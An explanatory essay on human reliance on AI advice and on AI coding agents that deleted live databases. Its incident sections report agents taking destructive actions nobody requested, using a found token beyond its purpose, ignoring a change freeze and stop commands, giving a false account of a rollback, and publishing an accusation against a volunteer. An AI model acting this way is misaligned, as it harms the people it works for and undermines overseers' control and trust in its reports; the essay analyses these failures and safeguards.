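He puts the argument into a simple mathematical model. The machine gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1, and a score near either end means the answer is nearly certain. The recruiter can find out the truth with some effort, and she does so only when the chance that the machine is wrong outweighs that effort. She makes no errors with a useless machine, because she checks everybody, or with a perfect one, even though she checks nobody. Between these extremes she accepts some bad advice, so errors rise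 and then fall as the machine improves, much as Norman argued.

For example, suppose half the candidates are suitable and checking one costs a fifth of what a right decision is worth. If the machine alone is right 75 percent of the time, the equations imply that the recruiter leaves 40 percent of cases to it and is wrong in 4 percent of all cases. If the machine is right 97 percent of the time, she leaves 94 percent of cases to it and is wrong in about 1 percent of all cases. Her error rate peaks when the machine is right a little over 80 percent of the time, but the peak is barely higher than 4 percent.

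The errors start at zero only because the model assumes that a person who makes the effort is always right. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this is unrealistic, and the recruiters who worked alone were wrong 28 percent of the time. When people are this fallible, a mediocre machine can reduce total errors even if they check it less.

The timings only partly fit the explanation. The model predicts that people work hardest with no machine and less hard as the machine improves. But recruiters with the 85 percent adviser spent about as long on each application as recruiters with none, and those with the 75 percent adviser spent one and a half times as long. The number of clicks hardly differed. The evidence that weak advice made recruiters work longer is therefore stronger than the evidence that good advice made them less attentive. Perhaps recruiters with weak advice had to assess the advice as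 well as the application, like the operators in Bainbridge's paper.

The paper does not report how often recruiters caught the adviser's errors, and its other figures don't give a believable estimate. Recruiters followed the 85 percent adviser about 74 percent of the time and the 75 percent adviser about 53 percent of the time. If following means making the same yes-or-no decision, these figures and the accuracy results imply that recruiters caught about half of the better adviser's errors and about 95 percent of the weaker one's. Catching more of the weaker adviser's errors fits the effort explanation. But people who are right 72 percent of the time on their own could hardly catch 95 percent of a machine's errors, so the measurements or the adjustments must be distorting the result.

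Recruiters also rejected much correct advice. They overruled the almost perfect adviser in about 15 percent of cases, although they knew its record, and so lowered accuracy from more than 99 percent to 85 percent. With the 85 percent adviser, they lowered it to 74 percent. Collins concludes that an employer should remove the recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one. That is right for guessing maths scores from a few facts, where the algorithm had been tested against the correct answers. But an employer hiring for a real job usually cares about more than one ability and has no set of correct answers to test an algorithm against.

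### GPT-4 and 758 consultants

In 2023 Dell'Acqua and eight others ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7 percent of the firm's consultants who did not manage others. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of a paper they first released in September 2023. The researchers use "jagged frontier" to mean the uneven boundary of what AI can do, where two tasks that seem equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides.

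About half of the consultants had to develop a new shoe for a neglected market. Their 18 tasks included proposing ideas, dividing customers into groups and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4, then the most capable model available, gave useful answers to tasks like these. The other half advised a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most growth potential. The spreadsheet for this case looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion when given only the instructions and the files.

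Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after some training in how to write prompts.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: quality out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand: right answer | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
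| Brand: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand: coherence of the advice out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed more work, finished it faster and did it better. Those who had scored in the lower half on an earlier task without AI improved by 31 percent, and those in the upper half by 11 percent, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). On the brand case, the two groups with GPT-4 were on average 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than consultants without it.

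The brand case required judgement in the sense used here, because consultants had to notice that the spreadsheet was misleading. Most of those who worked alone did. Most of those with GPT-4 also got it right, so they either rejected its conclusion or never relied on it. But access to GPT-4 made mistakes more likely, even though the consultants were doing familiar work and knew that the results could affect their bonuses.

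The loss of 19 points measures the harm when the model fails, not how often it fails. The researchers revised their tasks several times to make sure they had one that GPT-4 would get wrong. The experiment also can't show that errors peak at middling ability, because everyone with AI used the same model. A weaker model might have done less harm because nobody would have trusted it, and a stronger one might have found the clue in the interviews.

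### Wrong answers in good prose

People often judge work they can't easily check by how well it is written. The graders who scored the coherence of the brand advice did not know the right answer, like a manager who hasn't read the files. Among answers written without AI, they gave wrong ones an average of 5.3 and right ones 6.0, so coherence gave at least some indication of whether an answer was correct.

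GPT-4 raised the scores of both right and wrong answers. The researchers estimate that a wrong answer written with its help scored about 7, a point more than a right answer written without it. A manager who chose between the two by the quality of the writing would tend to pick the wrong answer. The direction of the effect is clear enough, but the exact figures are uncertain because only about 20 of the consultants without AI got the case wrong.

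Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. A model's stated confidence may also be a poor guide to accuracy. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, describe 2024 research in which language models mostly gave confidence ratings of 80 to 100 percent whether or not they were right.

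This complicates Norman's proposed remedy, which was to have machines comment as they work. GPT-4 produced plenty of commentary, but it was about as polished when the conclusion was wrong as when it was right. Feedback helps only if it changes when something goes wrong, and a fluent explanation of a mistake may be worse than none.

### Better than people, worse than the machine

Two experiments can't show how people usually perform with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. It compared people working with AI to people alone, and to either people or AI alone, whichever did better. In October 2026 the same three researchers released a second analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, of 1,955 results from 420 papers. It covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

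Both analyses use Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two group averages in standard deviations so that experiments with different measures can be combined. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.5 means that the average person with AI did better than about 69 percent of people without it.

| People with AI compared with | 2024 analysis (95% interval) | 2026 analysis (95% interval) |
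|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The two rows are compatible. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were right 72 percent of the time alone and 74 percent with the better of the two imperfect advisers, but that adviser alone would have been right 85 percent of the time. In the 2024 analysis, combining people and AI likewise produced a loss where the AI was better alone, but a gain where people were better alone.

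The first row is relevant to deciding whether to give staff an AI tool, and the second to deciding whether to keep staff involved. The second row sets a demanding standard, because when two performers are about equal, chance alone will put one ahead. It also rests on fewer results, since only 171 of the 1,955 in the newer analysis come from experiments that tested the AI alone. Excluding the outlying experiments shrinks the shortfall to −0.20.

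On average, imperfect AI has not made people perform worse than they did without it, which is evidence against the broader version of Norman's claim. In the newer analysis, people also gained more from AI when it was better than they were at the task. However, a meta-analysis could easily miss a peak in errors at some middle level of AI ability, because it combines different tasks and sorts AI systems only by whether they did better or worse than the people. It also averages over whole experiments, so many small gains in speed or quality can outweigh a rare but disastrous error.

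Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular office. In the newer analysis, smaller experiments showed larger gains over people alone, which can be a sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the results for this analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers by hand at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

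### What has changed since 2024

The recruiter experiment, the consultant experiment and the 2024 meta-analysis all studied AI from before 2025. The recruiters' algorithms date from 2020 or earlier, the consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and most of the systems in the meta-analysis only classified or predicted things. Models have improved a great deal since. Margondai and colleagues describe an OpenAI test with 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, in which professionals compared results without knowing who had produced them. They rated the best model of 2025 as good as or better than a human expert on just under half of the tasks, roughly three times the figure for the previous year's models. Later models have probably done better still. However, the test included OpenAI's own products, and it measured AI working alone, so it does not show whether a person would notice the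 AI's errors.

A current model might well solve the brand case. That would move the boundary without making it easier to see, and people who had seen the model succeed more often would have less reason to look for it. The newer meta-analysis somewhat supports this worry, since people with generative AI still did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The gap looks larger than in 2024, but the intervals overlap, so it may not have grown. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many of them probably used models well behind those of 2026.

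### Training, incentives and thinking first

The consultant experiment tested whether training in how to write prompts would help. The training slightly improved the quality of work on the shoe tasks but seems to have backfired on the brand case. The trained consultants spent less time on that case, and 60 percent of them got it right, compared with 71 percent of those who had GPT-4 without training. If the training had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in twelve. The training covered how to get good answers out of the model, which may have raised people's trust in it without helping them recognise bad answers. The experiment did not test training on examples of the model's failures.

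*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that consultants who worked actively with GPT-4, in either of two different ways, coped better with its uneven abilities than those who used it passively. This doesn't show that teaching consultants to work actively would help, because nobody had assigned them to a way of working, and the more active users may simply have been better consultants.

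Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might keep people attentive. This follows from the effort explanation, since a larger reward makes checking more worthwhile. Neither of his experiments tested this, because all participants in each experiment could earn the same rewards. The experiments do show that ordinary incentives are not enough to keep people attentive. The recruiters could earn a bonus of up to half an average hour's pay, and the firm told supervisors which consultants finished in the top fifth.

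Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. Mitchell and colleagues explain that people are more likely to agree with an AI decision if they see it before forming their own. They recommend building in pauses that make the user think, but they do not test such designs. Independent reading worked well for the Swedish radiologists who judged each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, but it loses much of the time the AI could save. In an office where the AI is there to write the first draft, people may not accept it for long.

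In the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more over working alone when the AI explained its answers, but the explanations may not have caused the larger gain. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as a lead for future experiments, because the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways and because the team tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. Average performance could also rise while people catch a smaller share of the AI's errors, since a persuasive explanation makes them more likely to accept an answer whether it is right or wrong.

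They found better results, with the same reservations, when people and AI did different parts of a task. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested one such division in a field experiment on hiring. They randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test. AI-led interviews raised job offers by 12 percent, although professional recruiters had predicted otherwise.

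The recruiters in that experiment received no recommendation from the AI. They had to read the interview and decide for themselves, so they had little opportunity to stop thinking. The experiment compared one AI interviewer with human ones, so it can't show whether a weaker AI interviewer would have done worse than either.

It is less clear that the person should always keep the final decision. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) report another field experiment, in which AI assessed candidates. They concluded that the AI detected soft skills and potential that human recruiters missed, and that the recruiters' assessments showed several cognitive biases.

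## AI agents that deleted live data

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task in steps, running commands and sending requests to other computers. Unlike the tools that gave the consultants and recruiters advice, it carries out actions itself, often without a person approving each one. Since 2025, several agents have destroyed live data during ordinary software work.

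### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depend on. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the date. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the loss the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, while the data were still missing.

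According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where programmers try out changes away from the live system. It ran into a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. It needed an API token, which works as a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web addresses, and Crane did not know that it could also be used to delete storage.

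The agent then sent Railway a single request. Railway required no confirmation, and within nine seconds the request had deleted the live database and the backups stored with it. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

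On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed to ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Those 30 minutes don't include the more than 30 hours during which Crane had no answer. Tom's Hardware described the data as restored "apparently in full".

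### What Railway confirmed

Four days after the deletion, Railway published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It supports Crane on the most important point and differs from him on two others.

| | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The request | One request deleted the live volume, with no confirmation | Agrees, and adds that there was no way to undo it |
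| The token | Nobody can limit a Railway token to one environment or one kind of action | Narrower tokens existed, but the easiest route produced the broadest kind |
| The backups | Railway kept them in the same volume, so they went with it | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway also kept copies elsewhere |
| The agent's task | A routine job in staging | Agrees that nobody had asked for a deletion, but offers no separate evidence |

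Both sides are partly right about tokens. Railway did offer tokens that worked only in one project or one environment, and the request would probably have failed with a token limited to staging. But Abdelwahab distinguishes these tokens by where they work rather than what they allow, and he mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that a user has authorised. Crane wanted a token that could only change web addresses, which Railway does not seem to have had.

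Crane had good reason to fear that the backups were gone, because according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes its backups. Railway turned out to be better prepared than its documentation suggested.

Railway could see the request but presumably not the agent's conversation with its user. Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment and reported no reply from either. The evidence for the credential mismatch, the search for a token and the agent's instructions is therefore Crane's account and what the agent wrote afterwards.

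### The written "confession"

When Crane asked the agent to explain its actions, it listed the rules it had broken. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it should have asked first. Crane treated this as an admission, and so did many headline writers.

The agent's explanation is better evidence of what a language model writes when asked why it deleted a database than of why the deletion happened. The model generated it afterwards, and it would probably have sounded just as frank if something else had led to the deletion. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* sensibly advised readers to treat the details with caution, since some of them came from the chatbot.

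Crane says the rules quoted in the text match Cursor's published instructions and his own project's, so that part can be checked. The main rule quoted forbids destructive commands in git, the software that tracks versions of code. The agent deleted a storage volume with a web request, which is not a git command, so it went against the rule's purpose without breaking its wording. A competent programmer would have seen that a ban on erasing code history also covers erasing the company's data, and no list of rules can fully replace that sort of judgement.

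### Three other losses

An earlier case shows that an agent's account of its own actions can be unreliable. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was trying out an agent from the coding company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent wrote that it had panicked and that Replit's rollback function, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to a post of his that LatestLY reproduced. Since the agent was wrong about the rollback, which Lemkin could check, its claim to have panicked deserves little weight.

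Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company then began automatically separating test databases from live ones and started work on a mode that would let the agent plan but not change anything. The freeze seems to have been an instruction to the agent that the software did not enforce.

The facts of the next case are less clear. In December 2025, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that shows customers their cloud spending went down in part of mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the outage lasted 13 hours, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

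Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees told the newspaper that AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineer had not needed the usual second approval. The employees also described an earlier disruption involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon told the newspaper that the earlier disruption had not affected a customer-facing service, and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

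Amazon is right that an engineer with those permissions could have caused the same outage, but that doesn't mean an engineer would have tried to fix a live service by deleting it. After the outage, Amazon began requiring a second person's review for access to live systems. In *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, The Decoder suggested that this was hard to reconcile with blaming the user, but a second review is a sensible response to human error too.

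The most recent of these losses occurred in July 2026 and involved a newer model, Claude Opus 5. The account rests on one developer's Reddit post, which Antipov (2026) retold in a Russian article, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands unsupervised. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it wipes before use. The agent gave it the live database instead, so the command wiped that.

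All 22 tables were reset, and the developer could restore only part of the data from backups and other sources. Unlike the PocketOS agent, this agent apparently did not set out to delete anything, and it reported the damage without being asked. It wrote that it had to stop and check for harm, then that the database was destroyed and that it was at fault. This report was more useful than Replit's false statement about the rollback, but it came too late to save the data.

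### An engineer at GitLab

People deleted live databases by mistake long before AI agents did. One of the best-documented cases happened on 31 January 2017 at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes it in detail.

GitLab kept its data on a primary server and copied it continuously to a secondary one. That evening a surge of activity, partly from spammers, broke the copying. To restart it, an engineer had to empty the secondary server and copy everything across again, but the copying program hung and displayed nothing useful. He suspected that leftover files were blocking it and decided to clear the directory again, but he ran the command on the primary server by mistake. He noticed within a second or two and stopped it, but only about 4.5 of 300 gigabytes remained.

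In its first notice, GitLab (2017) wrote that the engineer had planned to stop for the night around eleven, had stayed because of the copying problem, and was getting frustrated. Popular accounts describe him as tired, but the notice doesn't use that word.

GitLab's backups were in a worse state than PocketOS's, as none of its five ways of copying or backing up data was working reliably. The nightly backup had been failing because it used the wrong version of a program, and the mail system had rejected the emails reporting the failure. GitLab recovered only because the same engineer happened to have copied the database six hours earlier for a test. The site was down for about 18 hours and permanently lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

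### What is different about the agents?

| | Had anyone asked for a deletion? | Why could it reach live data? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab engineer, 2017 | Yes, but on the other server | It was his job | Six hours of data lost |
| Replit agent, 2025 | No, and the user had forbidden changes | Test and live data were not kept apart | Recovered by rollback |
| Kiro, 2025 | Not according to the reports | It had the engineer's permissions | One service down for 13 hours |
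| Cursor at PocketOS, 2026 | No | It found a token with full access | Recovered on the second day after |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 | No | The developer had connected it | Partly recovered |

Any command that erases a disk is fast, whether a person or an AI agent sends it, so speed explains less than readers might infer from the headlines about nine seconds. The engineer at GitLab destroyed nearly 300 gigabytes in less time than that.

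The agents and the engineer all had wide permissions that let them reach live data. That access explains how much damage they did, but not why they took the wrong action.

Publicity skews which incidents are known. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, according to Leib. A small firm whose own programmer wiped a database would seldom get an article, and GitLab's case is famous largely because the company chose to publish everything, including a live video of the recovery.

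The remaining difference seems to be that the agent acted on a guess without asking, although the engineer guessed too. His guess about leftover files was wrong, because the program was waiting for the primary server to respond without showing that it was, which is the missing feedback that Norman complained about. But emptying the secondary server was a normal part of the repair and would have done no harm on the right machine. At PocketOS, the deletion was not part of the task, and the agent used access that nobody had given it for that purpose. A programmer could do the same, but most would know to ask the owner before using a password found in an unrelated file.

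Abdelwahab overstates the difference between people and agents. He writes that people know the difference between staging and production and stop to ask for help after a mistake, while an agent tends to keep going. But GitLab's engineer knew which server was which and still wiped the wrong one, and the agent in the July 2026 case stopped and reported what it had done.

Programmers have long used scripts, which are fixed lists of commands, for routine work on servers. Scripts are less capable than AI agents. A typical script stops with an error message when it meets a credential mismatch, because nobody wrote an instruction to look for another password, so it fails obviously, as Bainbridge wanted. The PocketOS agent was capable enough to find a way round the mismatch but did not recognise that it should have stopped. This fits Norman's description of intermediate ability better than most of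 the aviation cases do.

There is no fully capable system to complete the comparison, because no agent has a public record of maintaining live databases unsupervised.

### Incidents without a total

Five cases that people remember because they went badly can't show how often agents fail, and neither can a much longer list. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. They classed an incident as low autonomy if a person had taken part in each of the system's contributions, and as high autonomy if the system had been left to work alone. They counted 453 low-autonomy and 242 high-autonomy incidents, and every kind of failure occurred at both levels.

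These counts don't show whether agents are safer when they work alone, because nobody knows how many tasks people gave to either kind of system. Ten serious deletions last year would be a rate of one in a million if agents did ten million database jobs, but one in ten thousand if they did a hundred thousand. Wang and colleagues don't claim that agents are safer alone, and they warn that their counts describe only what the public record contains. They also checked 280 of the 2,775 entries their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in all.

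The taxonomy is more useful for describing how failures change when people delegate more. In the largest category, with 261 incidents, the system went beyond what the user had asked for. When the system had little autonomy, this often spoiled a single output. For example, a student asked an image program to make her photograph look more professional, and it lightened her skin. When the system had more autonomy, it could have real-world effects. A journalist asked one agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

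Other categories concern what a person can still do once something has gone wrong. In the PocketOS deletion, there was no time to intervene. In another case, an agent began deleting a user's emails in bulk and kept going despite repeated commands to stop. Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on the agent's setup, not only on the model. That is plausible, but their cases differ in model, task and setup, so they can't show how much each matters.

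It also has the weaknesses of its sources. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro bypassed a required two-person approval, but the Financial Times reported only that the engineers had not needed that approval in this case.

### Measuring reliability

Tests can supply the total number of tasks attempted, which incident lists lack, because researchers know how many tasks they set. Most tests report only the share of tasks an agent completes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that this figure hides what matters most to somebody relying on the agent. They tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and measured four other qualities, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

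The first is consistency, or whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeds at a task, its score for that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

and its overall score is the average across tasks. Suppose one agent succeeds in nine runs out of ten on every task. Another always succeeds at nine tasks and always fails at the tenth. Both succeed 90 percent of the time, but the first scores 0.64 for consistency and the second scores 1. The owner of the second agent can learn which task to do by hand. The owner of the first can watch a task go well many times and still have no assurance about the next run.

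Robustness is how well performance holds up when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user words the request differently. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and it comes closest to testing whether a machine can recognise cases it can't handle. An agent that fails after stating 95 percent confidence gets a much larger penalty than one that fails after stating 20 percent, because only the second gave its user a reason to check.

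The fourth quality, safety, combines how often an agent breaks a rule, such as a ban on destructive operations, with how serious the consequences are. An agent that causes the most severe grade of harm in one task out of a hundred would still score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall score, so that good results on other qualities don't obscure rare but severe harm.

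They found that over about two years of new models, ability improved greatly but overall reliability improved only slightly, and the leading companies' models scored close together. They identified consistency and predictability as the areas most in need of work. This is the best evidence here that ability and dependability can grow at different rates. But the overall score leaves out safety, so the finding offers little direct evidence of how often agents delete things they shouldn't. The study also doesn't cover models released later in 2026.

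Small differences in reliability matter because agents do so many tasks. An agent that makes a destructive error once in 10,000 tasks on average would look flawless in almost any test. But if a company gives it 100 tasks a day, the chance of at least one such error within 100 days is about 63 percent.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures whether an agent can finish a whole job. It draws on 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, taking 28.9 hours on average. Trained evaluators compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of the 230 projects used for scoring, or about six.

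That result is a year old and should not be taken as a measure of today's agents, but it still shows that agents can do well on short tasks and much worse on complete jobs. The index is less informative about judgement, because it leaves out projects that require contact with other people. Unlike a freelancer, an agent in this test could not ask the client about something missing from the instructions. Its failures were also harmless, because they led to rejected work, such as a drawing, and not to lost data, such as bookings.

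### Does greater capability bring judgement?

Crane stressed that he had paid for what he considered the best model available, so nobody could tell him he should have bought a better one. Three months later, a newer model from the same company deleted another live database. This is consistent with tests by Rabanser and colleagues, in which reliability improved much less than accuracy.

These incidents don't prove that models' judgement has failed to improve. People give better models longer tasks and wider access, so disasters could continue at the same pace even if each new model were more careful on any given task. Recognising an exception is also an ability, and there is no obvious reason why training could not improve it. The agent that reported its own damage in July 2026 may be a small sign of such improvement, but it is only one case.

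The evidence undermines the idea that judgement comes automatically with skill at the task. An agent can get better at finding a way round obstacles without getting better at recognising which ones are there for a reason. Its greater skill then makes a lapse in judgement more dangerous. At PocketOS, for example, a weaker agent might never have found the token.

A direct test would give successive models the same routine job with a trap in it, such as a missing permission and a password left where the model can find it, and count how often each one stops to ask. It would also need jobs with no trap, because an agent that asks about everything would get a perfect score on the first kind despite being useless in practice.

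### Permissions, undo and backups

Owners can prevent most of these losses by limiting what their agents can do, without waiting for the agents' judgement to improve. Boeing made MCAS less dangerous mainly in the same way.

Narrow permissions are the simplest limit. An agent working in staging doesn't need access to live data, and an agent studying a database usually needs only read access. Either restriction would probably have prevented the deletion at PocketOS and the one in July 2026. But an agent without access to the live system can't repair it, which is often what people want it to do.

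Reversible actions help when an agent does need that access. Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours, including those that programs request. It already delayed deletions made through its website, but the agent had used an older route without the delay. A safeguard has to apply where the deletion happens. Crane makes the same argument about written rules for agents, which he calls "advisory, not enforcing". An agent can also use a permitted tool on the wrong thing. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far when he claims that an agent can't go rogue through Railway's newer connection, because the connection offers only a fixed set of tools.

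Changing the tools can also help. Will Madden's *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) argues that these disasters are failures of tools, not agents. Madden works for Prisma, which makes the program involved in the July 2026 loss, and was promoting a new version with no reset command and no shadow database. He has a point, since a command for comparing databases should not be able to erase one. But a safer command would not have helped PocketOS, where the agent requested a deletion and the request went through.

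Separate backups are the last resort, and they rescued PocketOS. They have to be stored where a request that deletes the live data can't reach them, and somebody has to practise restoring them, or they may fail when needed, as GitLab's did. After its outage, GitLab focused on making recovery quick and showing engineers clearly which server they were using. It decided against blocking dangerous commands because that would protect against only one kind of mistake.

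Crane also wants a person to confirm every destructive action through a step that an agent can't complete by itself. That would have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, provided the person read the request before deciding whether to approve it. Each approval also takes up the reviewer's attention.

Backups and delays work because a company can restore data. They help less when an agent spends money or writes to strangers. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which a volunteer rejected a coding agent's contribution to a software project, and the agent then looked him up and published a post accusing him of discrimination. The agent's owner could delete the post, but people who had read it would still remember the accusation.

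## What checking an unreliable machine costs

Requiring a person to approve an AI agent's destructive commands protects a company only if that person reads them, and people can easily skip the reading when nearly every command is fine. To see how this can affect the number of errors, suppose that people working alone make 30 errors in 1,000 cases. Their employer then asks them to supervise a machine, and they check it less closely the more reliable it is.

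| Per 1,000 cases | Machine's errors | Catch rate | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | none | none | 30 |
| Machine wrong in 20% of cases, watched closely | 200 | 90% | 20 |
| Machine wrong in 5% of cases, mostly trusted | 50 | 30% | 35 |
| Machine wrong in 1% of cases, hardly checked | 10 | 10% | 9 |

Replacing the machine that is wrong in 20 percent of cases with the one that is wrong in 5 percent raises the number of remaining errors from 20 to 35, which is more than people make without a machine.

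### When a better machine leaves more errors

Let *e* be the machine's error rate and *c*(*e*) the catch rate, which depends on *e* because people adjust how closely they check. The share of cases that end in an error is

*e* × (1 − *c*(*e*))

In the example, the machine's errors fell to a quarter, but the share that people missed rose sevenfold, from 10 to 70 percent. Remaining errors increase whenever the missed share grows by a larger factor than the machine's errors shrink. For a small improvement in the machine, this condition becomes

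*e* × *c′*(*e*) > 1 − *c*(*e*)

Here *c′*(*e*), the slope of the catch rate, is how fast the catch rate falls as the machine's error rate falls. Suppose the catch rate falls in a straight line from 90 to 30 percent as the error rate falls from 20 to 5 percent. The slope is then 4, and the condition holds until the error rate has fallen to about 11 percent. Remaining errors peak there at about 51 per 1,000 and decline as the machine improves further.

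A peak like this is possible but not inevitable. If the three catch rates were 90, 70 and 60 percent, the number of uncaught errors would fall steadily, from 20 to 15 to 4. Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters is some evidence that people check better machines less, but it doesn't establish how steeply the catch rate falls.

The harm is also limited, because people can't miss more errors than the machine makes. A machine that is wrong in less than 3 percent of cases would make fewer errors than the people in this example even if nobody checked it. As long as supervisors don't change correct answers to wrong ones, a machine can only do worse overall than manual work if it is less accurate than the people it replaces.

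The example also leaves out the time checking takes. Suppose a check takes three minutes and always finds an error if there is one. If the machine is wrong in 20 percent of cases, finding each error takes 15 minutes of checking on average, but if it is wrong in 1 percent, finding each one takes five hours. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) describes a model by Bastani and Cachon in which paying people to stay vigilant becomes so expensive as AI improves that a firm may prefer a less reliable system.

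Some output is much quicker to check than the rest. Catalini, Hui and Wu point out in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that the first AI products to spread widely produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds. Checking a long legal argument or a change to a large program may take nearly as long as doing the work.

### Why a sensible worker might stop checking

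People may check too little even if they are neither lazy nor overconfident. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who knows exactly how good the AI is. She does whatever suits her best when deciding whether to do a task by hand or delegate it to the AI, and how much effort to spend checking the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself.

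| Symbol | Meaning | Value in their example |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | chance that the worker delegates the task | she chooses |
| *s* | effort she spends checking | she chooses |
| *p*ₐ | chance that the AI gets the task right | 65% |
| *p*ᵥᵥ | chance that she gets it right by hand | 75% |
| *φ*(*s*) | chance that she detects an AI error | depends on her effort and her skill at checking |

The chance that the task ends up right is

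(1 − *d*) × *p*ᵥᵥ + *d* × *p*ₐ + *d* × (1 − *p*ₐ) × *φ*(*s*) × *p*ᵥᵥ

The sum consists of the tasks she does well by hand, the tasks the AI gets right, and the AI errors she detects and corrects.

The worker and her employer value the outcome differently. In the example, getting a task right rather than wrong is worth 14 units to her and 26 to the employer, and the employer counts only 30 percent of her effort. Suppose she is poor at checking, and doing the task by hand takes her 2 units of effort. If she delegates it without checking, she saves those 2 units but loses 1.4 (0.10 × 14) because the chance of success falls by 0.10, so she delegates. The employer loses 2.6 units (0.10 × 26) and gains only 0.6 from her saved effort. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation.

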